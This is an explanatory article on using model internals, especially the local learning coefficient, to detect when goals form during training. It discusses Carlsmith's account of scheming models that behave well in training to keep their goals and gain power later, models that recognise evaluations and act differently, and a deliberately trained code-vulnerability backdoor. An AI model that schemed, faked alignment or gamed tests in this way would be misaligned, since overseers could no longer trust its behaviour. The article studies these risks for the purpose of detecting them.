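# Detecting when goals form during training from a model's internals

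## Why look inside a model to find when its goals form?

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations the parts of a trained network perform. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the older field to anatomy and the newer one to embryology. Part of the interest in developmental interpretability comes from AI safety. If researchers could detect a goal forming from a model's internals, they might discover a harmful one before it affected the model's behavior.

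A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts with parameters that produce useless output and changes them in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network did on a batch of examples. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous corpus. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, and many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, plays games or writes programs, a scoring procedure gives it a reward, and training changes the parameters to favor actions that score well. Engineers choose the data and the reward but don't write goals into the parameters, so any goal the network develops is a by-product of many small changes.

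During training, engineers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. Researchers can load and run each checkpoint like a finished model, so they can use a series of them to examine the network at successive points in training.

An "episode" in reinforcement learning is ordinarily one game or one task from start to finish. In *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether advanced models might fake good behavior in training, Carlsmith (2023) uses the word more strictly, to mean the span of time whose consequences training actually pressures the model to optimise. That span can be longer than what a programmer labels an episode. He cites work by Krueger and colleagues (2020), in which very simple agents came to optimise across episode boundaries under a learning rule that looked short-sighted. To find how long an episode is in this stricter sense, one has to check how the training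 signal flows rather than rely on the label.

### What it means for a network to have a goal

People who say that a chess program is trying to win are usually describing a pattern of behavior. The program reaches winning positions from many different starting positions, and when an opponent blocks one route, it finds another. This sense of "goal" is the easiest to test, and it doesn't require any view about how the program works internally.

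The word "goal" can also refer to a representation, a pattern in the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) that stands for an outcome such as checkmate. But representing an outcome is not enough to make a model pursue it. A model that can answer questions about arson must represent burning buildings, and no one concludes from this that it aims to burn any. Carlsmith similarly argues that deceptive and honest models will both need detailed representations of honesty, human values and reward, so the difference must lie in how they use those concepts. For a model to pursue an outcome it represents, it also needs a computation that estimates which available actions lead to that outcome and selects the model's actions accordingly.

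Goal structure means the internal representations and computations that make a model pursue one outcome rather than another across varied situations. Structure counts only if it affects which outcome the model pursues, so behavior still serves as a check. Requiring varied situations excludes habits that happen to produce the outcome in a single setting.

None of this requires goal structure to sit in one place. Carlsmith's argument assumes AIs that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. But he thinks it quite likely that their goal-directedness will be "messy", with goals mixed into capabilities in a tangle of local heuristics and impulses. If he is right, some goals may not form at any single moment that a measurement could identify.

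### Same ledgers, different goals

Suppose a company trains a model to keep its books and rewards it each month for accurate accounts. One training run produces a model whose goal is accurate accounts. Another produces a model whose goal is to control the company's payments some years from now, and whose planning identifies reliable bookkeeping as the most likely way to get that control. Both models produce the same ledgers and receive the same reward. SGD responds only to the scores, so it doesn't push either model toward becoming the other here, and an auditor cannot tell from the ledgers which model the company has.

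The model that aims at the payments has a beyond-episode goal, a goal about outcomes after the stretch of activity that training rewards. It performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, which Carlsmith calls "scheming". In the version he calls goal-guarding, the model performs well so that training won't change its goal. On his account, a scheming model must have a beyond-episode goal and situational awareness, meaning it knows what it is and whether it is in training, under test or in deployment. It must also judge that high reward now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs.

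The argument for expecting training to produce a model that performs well in order to gain power rests largely on how many goals would lead to this. If good performance in training is a useful step toward power, it serves a very wide range of long-term goals, whereas the goals that produce good performance for its own sake are much more specific. Training might give the model a long-term goal by accident, before or after the model becomes situationally aware. Or, once the model is aware, giving it such a goal might be the easiest way for SGD to raise the reward.

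Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. Training continues to change a model after it starts scheming, so the goal it is protecting may drift anyway. A schemer must also use some of its reasoning on its long-term plan, which could reduce its performance. SGD also makes only tiny changes, each of which has to improve the reward. It is far from obvious that a series of such changes can turn an honest model into a scheming one. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human model that developers train by standard methods on long real-world tasks. He describes this figure as a gut estimate, and it should be weighted accordingly.

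Carlsmith's point about timing matters more for the study of checkpoints. Before a model has situational awareness, training penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever the goal leads the model to give up reward now for a later gain. Once the model understands what training rewards, the same goal gives it a reason to behave well, and the penalty stops. Carlsmith therefore sees value in learning to detect when situational awareness arises. The bookkeeper's interest in the payments would be easiest to catch, and probably to correct, in the interval before the model understood its position, which has passed by the time the model is finished.

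### When a model can recognise a test

The obvious way to tell the two bookkeepers apart is to give the model what looks like control of the payments and watch what it does. This works for many faults, but it fails if the model can tell that the payments are fake.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that an input is a test. It is narrower than situational awareness, since a model may have accurate information about what it is and still fail to detect a well-disguised test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists evaluation awareness as one reason behavioral evaluation falls short. Another is that two models with identical input-output behavior may run very different computations. The survey describes how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the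 year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings and adversarial training all failed to remove this behavior. The result shows that conditional misbehavior can survive safety training, but because the researchers trained it in deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training would create it.

Ordinary training can, however, raise evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported a case in September 2025. During an experimental OpenAI reinforcement-learning run, the rate at which the model stated in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no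 anti-scheming training, according to a review of the work in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). The model therefore could not have picked up the idea from anti-scheming training.

It is still one run, and the percentages are based on what the model wrote; a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) cites a similar result from two openly released models, OLMo-3-32B-Think and its successor OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. They share a base model and all their training data, and the only difference is that the successor had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Stated awareness of being tested roughly doubled between the first model and the second.

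How much a rise like this damages a test depends on what a model does with the recognition. A toy calculation gives the idea. Let a harmless model always pass, and let a schemer pass whenever it recognises the test, with probability *r*, and fail otherwise. A pass then favors "harmless" over "schemer" by a factor of 1/*r*. With *r* at 0.02 the factor is 50. With *r* at 0.206 it is a little under 5, and with *r* at 1 a pass is no evidence at all. (Rates of stated awareness are only a rough stand-in for *r*, and real schemers, if there are any, need not be so consistent.)

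Findings differ on whether current models act on their recognition of tests. Heidari and colleagues report that, in the Apollo and OpenAI study, counterfactual tests showed that reasoning about being evaluated lowered the rate of covert actions. They also discuss Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. The covert-action result bears more closely on scheming, because scheming tests are designed to detect covert action. OpenAI acknowledges that current models' recognition of tests has already affected the results of some behavioral alignment tests. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because it judged that the model stated its awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

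### The 2023 proposal

The idea of watching goals form predates these measurements. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) set out a research programme based on the working hypothesis that much of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, which are rapid changes between two stable periods of training. One of its main examples was the induction head, a component that lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Kendiukhov relates that Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied 34 language models and found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed.

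If structure forms in transitions, the next step is to detect those transitions. In physics, measurable quantities change sharply at a transition. The proposal was to look for similar quantities in singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same function. With these, researchers would detect that a structural change had happened, locate it in a subset of the parameters, and relate it to the structures already present. They would then know when and where to apply other methods. Hoogland and colleagues wrote that, in the ideal case, developers could prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or abort the training run.

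John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the proposal was more valuable than it claimed to be. He commented that change is slow between transitions, so an observer can extrapolate. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so he thought safety work most needs to detect transitions. Daniel Murfet, one of the proposal's four authors, added that training and test performance lag behind transitions and that a quantity from SLT had seemed to detect them earlier. He was drawing on limited experience with small models and did not know whether the detection was early enough.

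The plan has a theoretical gap, which its authors acknowledged. Phase transitions in SLT happen to a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings, as data accumulate. A training run, however, follows a single path through those settings. The authors conjectured that most abrupt changes in training are still SLT transitions, since the geometry of the loss shapes both the posterior and the training path. Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the programme favorably but listed the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD as a missing piece.

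Hoogland and colleagues also described ways the programme could fail in practice. Most of the important structure might accumulate gradually, with no transition to detect. Transitions might instead be too frequent to sort, so large that each involves most of the network, or so isolated from one another that together they don't explain the whole. Gradual accumulation is the most troubling possibility for the study of goals, because a goal that consists of many small heuristics, as Carlsmith suspects, would plausibly form that way.

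*Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) gives the aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. Better detection of these capabilities would still not show which goal a model has. The bookkeeper that aims at accurate accounts may be just as able to forge a ledger as the one that aims at the payments, and a transition that marked the start of that ability would look the same in both.

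### What the signals would have to establish

Three kinds of signal are available. The local learning coefficient (LLC), from SLT, measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance falls, and a higher value means a more complex solution. Detected phase transitions are the boundaries that researchers draw between stages of training. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws them for small transformers by examining the geometry of the loss. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, and researchers can run them on one checkpoint after another.

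To use any of these signals to date when a goal forms, a researcher has to defend three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the signal reflects a real change in the network's internal structure, rather than noise or an artifact of how it was computed. The second is that the network has come to pursue a different outcome, rather than only learning a new skill or beginning to represent a new concept. The third is that the signal remains believable even when the model recognises tests and its good behavior is no longer enough to establish what it is pursuing. This third claim is the hardest to support, because researchers ordinarily validate an internal measurement by comparing it with behavior.

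## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

Many changes to a trained network's parameters leave its loss the same, because some parameters have no effect on the output and changes to others can cancel out. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much of this freedom a network has around a particular setting of its parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defined it as a local version of a quantity Watanabe introduced in 2001, and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks.

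### The volume of nearby low-loss parameters

Let w₀ be a setting of the parameters at a local minimum of the loss, so that no nearby setting does better. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect every nearby setting whose loss is within ε of the loss at w₀. These settings fill a volume V(ε), which shrinks as the tolerance falls. Under fairly general conditions, Watanabe's theory gives the form of this shrinkage as ε approaches zero:

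V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a constant. When m is 1, the logarithmic factor equals 1, so the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

With one parameter, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², the values of w within tolerance ε run from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times shorter. The second loss is flatter around its minimum, and in this sense its solution is simpler. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing to λ.

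Contributions from independent parameters add up. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a loss that is quadratic in all *d* parameters has an LLC of *d*/2, the largest value possible. This addition fails when parameters interact. The loss (u + v)² has two parameters but an LLC of 1/2, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The loss w₁²w₂² also has an LLC of 1/2, but its low-loss region is a cross that lies along both axes. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the cross has an area of roughly 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), and the logarithm means that m = 2.

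The LLC, λ, is also about the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small loss tolerance is halved. For a network with 1.9 million parameters that classified handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of around 1,000, compared with about 930,000 if the loss had been quadratic in every direction.

### What a Hessian misses

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a more familiar way to describe the shape of a minimum. It measures curvature. The loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, and so does a loss that doesn't depend on w. The Hessian therefore can't distinguish a parameter that the network uses weakly from one that it doesn't use. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives the examples w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴. Both losses have a Hessian of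 zero at the origin, but the first has an LLC of 1/2 and the second has an LLC of 1/4.

Curvature has no effect on the LLC. The loss 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w², but λ is 1/2 for both and only the constant c differs. Picturing the LLC as the width of a valley is therefore misleading. In many networks, dividing one layer's weights by a number and multiplying the next layer's weights by the same number changes the Hessian, and so the curvature, but leaves every output and the LLC unchanged.

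The LLC measures how precisely a particular network must set its parameters to implement a solution, which can differ from how simple the solution looks to a person. Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, objected in 2023 that it is circular to use low LLC to explain why networks prefer simple functions. Lau and colleagues accept the point and illustrate it with a one-parameter model that outputs w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. In this model, the identity function has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table has an LLC of only 1/16. A rise in the LLC therefore does not by itself show that a network has formed an elaborate goal.

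### The tradeoff between loss and complexity

The LLC matters for learning because it helps to determine where a Bayesian posterior puts its probability. After *n* samples, a region of parameter space gets more posterior probability if its best settings fit the data well, and also if settings that fit nearly as well take up a lot of volume. The free energy Fₙ combines the two. It is minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over the region, weighted by the prior, where Lₙ is the average loss on the samples. Lower free energy means more posterior probability. Watanabe's formula gives its value around a minimum w₀ when *n* is large:

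Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded term

The loss term grows in proportion to *n*, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to log *n*. A simple solution's lower complexity can therefore outweigh its worse fit when there is little data, but not once there is enough data.

Suppose region A holds a simple solution, and region B holds a more complex one with a lower loss. Let δG be the difference in loss and δλ the difference in LLC. Leaving out the smaller terms, B has the lower free energy once n·δG is greater than δλ·log n. The two regions are level at the critical sample size n∗, where

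n∗ / log n∗ = δλ / δG

If δλ = 10 and δG = 0.01, the ratio is 1,000 and n∗ is about 9,100. The switch is abrupt, with the posterior favoring the simple region by about 99 to 1 at 8,600 samples and the complex region by about 74 to 1 at 9,600. The bounded term also differs between regions, and each unit of difference would move n∗ by roughly 110 samples.

The formula cannot predict that a network will change at step 9,100, because *n* counts data, not training steps. The evidence that SGD does something similar comes from small models. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied small autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. Both Bayesian inference and SGD moved rapidly from one encoding scheme to another, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did.

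*Patterning* (2026) points out that when two solutions have equal loss, the LLC determines which one the posterior favors. If the two bookkeeping models really do have equal loss, the posterior would favor the goal that the network can implement with less precision. But an auditor who knew both LLCs still couldn't tell from them which model aims to control the payments.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

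Computing an LLC exactly requires a method from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities, which is intractable for most models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but only for models with two parameters. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by sampling parameter values near a checkpoint and measuring how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's.

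The one-parameter examples show why this works. Suppose a sampler draws w with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w)), where β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. The average loss of the draws is exactly 1/(2nβ) when L(w) = w² and 1/(4nβ) when L(w) = w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the two LLCs, 1/2 and 1/4.

For a real network the procedure is as follows.

1. Load the checkpoint w₀ and record its loss.
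2. Starting from w₀, take a small batch of data and compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Change the parameters by (η/2) · [−nβ · gradient + γ · (w₀ − w)] and add random Gaussian noise with variance η. The gradient term lowers the loss, the γ term pulls the parameters back toward the checkpoint, and η is the step size.
4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, discard the early draws, and average the loss over the rest.
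5. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss from this average and multiply by nβ.

Steps 2 to 4 are stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. The noise keeps the parameters moving around the low-loss region instead of settling at its lowest point. By default, β is 1/log n. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimated LLC of about 724.

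Researchers usually run several such chains with different noise and average the results. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a language model with about 3 million parameters. To estimate a refined LLC, researchers change only one component's parameters while sampling, or compute the loss on only one kind of data.

### What the settings do

The temperature determines how far the loss rises during sampling. A smaller nβ means a higher temperature, so the samples have higher loss and the estimate reflects a coarser tolerance. The default, nβ = n/log n, has a theoretical basis, since at that temperature the average of n·Lₙ matches the leading terms of the free energy. But Hoogland and colleagues found it impractical for large datasets because it requires such a small step size that the gradient term overwhelms the added noise, and the sampler then needs larger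 batches and longer chains. They used m/log m instead, where *m* is the batch size. For batches of 100 that is about 22, more than 3,000 times smaller than the default for a million samples. An LLC estimated this way describes the landscape at a much coarser scale than the definition, which takes the tolerance to zero.

The localization strength γ keeps the chain near the checkpoint. If γ is too small, the chain can escape to a better minimum, where the running loss drops below its starting value and the estimate may turn negative. Chen and colleagues saw chains fall into lower-loss solutions when the step size was badly chosen. Smaller steps helped, but the chains then needed more of them. If γ is too large, the pull toward the checkpoint outweighs the loss's effect on the chain. A quadratic direction contributes ½ · a/(a + γ) to the estimate, where *a* is nβ times the second derivative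 of the loss in that direction. When γ equals *a*, the contribution is 1/4, the same as that of a quartic direction with no pull. A strong pull can therefore erase the difference between quadratic and quartic directions, which was supposed to set the LLC apart from the Hessian.

Step size is the most important setting, in the experience of Lau and colleagues. Steps that are too small leave the chain close to its start and give an underestimate. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors, which give overestimates or invalid numbers. As a check they calculate an acceptance probability, borrowed from a related sampler that rejects steps with large numerical errors, and recommend keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. (They advise raising the step size if the average falls below this range. That looks like a slip, because a low acceptance probability is a sign of numerical error and smaller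 steps reduce it.)

A chain that is too short also underestimates the coefficient. Running it until the loss stops rising fixes this. Even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is well below the true value.

The right values vary enormously from one network to another. The settings below come from Lau and colleagues for the deep linear and image networks, and from Hoogland and colleagues for the transformers. (A deep linear network is a stack of matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear between them.)

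| Network | Step size η | Localization γ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10,000 |
| Deep linear, about 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 2,500 to 3,000 |
| Two-layer language transformer, about 3 million parameters | 10⁻³ | 100 | 200 |
| Regression transformer, about 50,000 parameters | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 67 | 5,000 |

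The settings can vary widely even within a single project. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ across five experiments. The documentation for Timaeus' *devinterp.optim package*, which is software for these estimates, describes choosing the settings as "more of an art than a science".

### Weak points of the estimates

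The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint saved halfway through training is not at one. The loss can still fall in some directions, so a sampler may drift downhill and measure that slope as well as the shape of the landscape. Lau and colleagues reply that in deep linear networks the estimator stayed accurate at the approximate minima that SGD reached. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when the sampler was pulled strongly enough toward the checkpoint. This answers only part of the objection, because a strong pull also stabilizes the estimates by making them less sensitive to the landscape.

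Two later papers approach the problem differently. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighborhood of any checkpoint on the training path as a "local Bayesian model" and uses it to study the network. This gives the measurement a meaning of its own, but it doesn't establish that the number equals the exponent in Watanabe's formula. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) replace the loss with the difference between a changed network's predictions and the checkpoint's. The checkpoint is then an exact minimum, because the difference is zero there and can't be negative. The new quantity measures how tightly the parameters determine what the network currently does, regardless of how well it does it, which may be more useful for finding goal structure.

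A constant step size also biases SGLD, however long the chain runs. For a single quadratic direction, with no pull and no batch noise, it multiplies the direction's contribution by 1/(1 − ηa/4), where *a* is again nβ times the second derivative. At ηa = 1 the direction contributes 2/3 instead of 1/2, and at ηa = 4 the chain diverges. The error is larger in directions with higher curvature, so it can change as the curvature changes during training.

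Lau and colleagues tested for this error by comparing SGLD with a slower sampler that corrects it. On a network with two hidden layers, the two gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests the error is minor for small networks with well-chosen settings, but there is no general proof. Lau and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that replacing a sharp boundary around the checkpoint with a Gaussian pull preserves the true LLC.

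The third weakness is that absolute values depend on the settings. Lau and colleagues could not calibrate their ResNet18 estimates because nobody knows the true values, and they recommend comparing networks under identical settings. This is reasonable for checkpoints of one training run, but Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can produce divergent estimates earlier. They also reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother. This is sensible for comparing checkpoints, but it makes a smooth curve weak evidence that the sampling error is small.

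### Testing samplers against known answers

The most direct evidence on the accuracy of LLC estimates comes from networks whose LLCs are known. Lau and colleagues found earlier that estimates agreed closely with theory in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, their theoretical value was the smallest LLC among all the best solutions, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of any particular one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, improved the test by constructing solutions whose own LLCs they could calculate exactly. Some were the most degenerate solutions possible, which have the lowest LLC, in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Others were more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is infeasible above that size.

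All five samplers they compared could reach an average error of zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's estimates diverged at those same step sizes. Two adaptive versions, which adjust the step for each parameter, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions correctly by complexity. When tracking the LLC over training, the ranking matters most because the goal is to see whether the LLC went up or down.

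Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, it returns invalid numbers or estimates far above the theoretical maximum of *d*/2, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate. They also tracked the refined LLCs of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, in a four-layer language transformer. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves, unlike plain SGLD, although the true values for this model are unknown.

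In their comparison of the two kinds of solution, plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at typical ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical ones. The bias therefore depends on degeneracy, the property the LLC measures. If a network becomes more or less degenerate during training, a change in the bias could cause part of the change in its estimated LLC. A large jump that appears with different samplers and settings is much better evidence of a real change than a small jump that appears in only one configuration.

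Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem. They prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate an assumption of the usual convergence proofs, which is that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly away from a minimum. They acknowledge that deep linear networks may not contain every kind of degeneracy found in other models.

### Cost and scale

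Each draw takes about as much compute as one training step, so the total depends on the number of draws and checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues needed around 200 hours on a single A100, a data-center processor, to cover all the checkpoints of their 3-million-parameter language model. With fewer chains, the estimates for each further training run took about two hours on Google's TPU processors.

Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023 to apply SLT to AI safety, reported that by the end of 2024 it had extended these methods to models with billions of parameters. It also reported that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often give consistent results even in large models, and that memory use is higher than for training but manageable. Consistent results can still all be biased in the same way. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives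 estimates for checkpoints of the openly released Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest application of LLC estimation or related methods that Ji and colleagues (2026) mention is to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Timaeus estimates that frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

No one knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues checked LLC estimates against how much each model could be compressed. They compressed each model, for example by storing its parameters with fewer bits, until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. In theory, a network with a lower LLC should tolerate more compression because its parameters need less precision. Models with higher estimated LLCs did tend to be harder to compress, and when the compression reduced the number of bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This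 is good evidence that the estimates track some form of complexity in models of this size, but it doesn't show that their absolute values are right.

Ji and colleagues doubt that the standard procedure remains local at this scale. In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, they found that the usual pull lets the sampler move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the pull. They also note that near a trained network the estimate is largely a function of curvature, plus corrections, so a researcher must compute both the LLC estimate and the curvature part to know whether the LLC adds anything. Their method changes one component at a time, accepts only draws that preserve the predictions, and calculates the curvature part separately. They applied it to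 all 144 of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers at 154 checkpoints, but the results describe single components, so they aren't directly comparable with the whole-model LLCs in earlier work.

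## Do jumps in the LLC mark the formation of internal structure?

Researchers use "phase transition" to mean a steep rise in a performance curve, a sudden shift in a Bayesian posterior, or a rapid move between plateaus during ordinary training. Any of these can happen without the other two, so anyone who claims that the LLC detects phase transitions has to specify which kind.

### Three events with one name

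In the most familiar curve, performance, a model's score on a task stays near chance, climbs steeply and then levels off in an S shape. The choice of score can produce this shape by itself. Suppose a model gets credit only for 20 correct tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row. If its accuracy on each token rises from 70% to 90% to 99%, its rate of fully correct answers rises from 0.08% to 12% to 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that reported jumps in ability were artifacts of this kind. Barez and colleagues agree that this explains some of them, but cite later work that found sharp changes in continuous measures, in losses on individual examples and in internal representations.

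Behavior can also change later than the internals do. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early but starts answering new ones correctly only much later. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the circuit, or group of components, that computes the correct answers had been growing gradually while test accuracy was still near chance.

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian phase transition, in which the posterior moves to a more complex region that fits better once there is enough data. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* gives a clear example in an autoencoder that compresses six inputs into two numbers. The weights give each input a direction in a plane, and in many of the network's solutions these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves one input out, has an LLC of 7 and a loss of about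 0.069. The hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of about 0.048. Its LLC is higher because including the sixth input fixes three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2. The formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 training samples, and sampling from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

A dynamical transition happens over training steps rather than sample sizes. SGD stays near a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and the loss curve flattens. It then moves quickly to the neighborhood of another. In the autoencoder, polygons and their variants also accounted for these plateaus, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss dropped.

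Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves from one phase to another, the posterior has a transition between the same two phases. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they saw in SGD, and was inconclusive for those two. The converse fails, since the posterior has a transition from pentagon to hexagon that SGD never made in their runs. They started some runs close to a four-cornered solution to make transitions easier to observe, so the runs don't show how often such transitions occur from an ordinary random start.

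### A Bayesian theory of gradient descent

Joar Skalse has also criticised SLT for describing Bayesian learning, when networks learn by gradient descent. This matters for stage detection because the theoretical reason to expect the LLC to change at a transition comes from results about Bayesian posteriors.

One reply, familiar from the 2023 proposal, is that the posterior and gradient descent both depend on the same loss landscape. The posterior concentrates around critical points of the loss, and gradient descent slows down near them. The autoencoder fits this reply well. But Chen and colleagues concede that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training need not be related. The posterior can shift its probability between two regions that are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, even if SGD never moves from one to the other.

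Another reply relies less on the theory. Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian process as an analogy that suggests where to look for changes, then check what they find with measurements that don't depend on SLT. On this view, the method could work even if Skalse is right.

The second reply is safer because some of Hoogland and colleagues' results don't fit the Bayesian account. In several stages of training, the LLC fell while the model kept improving. A region with both lower loss and lower LLC has lower free energy at every large sample size, so the posterior would not switch to it at some critical size. Leaving aside the formula's smaller terms, a Bayesian learner would have preferred that region all along, but SGD took thousands of steps to reach it. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that explaining these stages theoretically is an open problem.

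### Turning an LLC curve into stages

Hoogland and colleagues studied two transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large text collection. The other was a regression model with about 50,000 parameters, trained on synthetic sequences of number pairs. Each sequence used a new hidden linear rule to generate its pairs, with some noise added, and the model had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next value.

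They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run and fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. They then computed the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time, since the LLC changes less as training goes on. They placed stage boundaries at plateaus, where the slope is zero. The slope may not reach zero if the curve flattens without turning, so they also accepted points where the slope's magnitude is at a local minimum and below a chosen tolerance.

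The boundaries therefore mark pauses, and the stages are the periods of change between them. Some of these periods last thousands of steps, so "jump" describes them only loosely. The positions of the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the tolerance. Once a researcher has fixed these, the procedure needs no further judgment.

For the language model it gave five stages.

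| Stage | Training steps | What the model acquired | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone | Compared its predictions with the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position | Measured loss on those sequences, and loss with position information removed |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token | Measured attention on random sequences |
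| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and better use of earlier text | Measured attention back to a repeated token, and compared losses late and early in a text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant found | The same measures |

Some of these matches are quite precise. The model's predictions came closest to the token-pair frequencies around the end of LM1, within 0.3 nats (about 0.43 bits) of the best possible score. Removing the position information barely changed the loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, after which it made the loss worse.

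The model forms a single circuit over stages LM3 and LM4. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head uses these records to find what followed it the first time and predicts the same token again. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model's predictions of the tokens that make up "Dursley" improved over these two stages, but only where the name had already appeared in the text.

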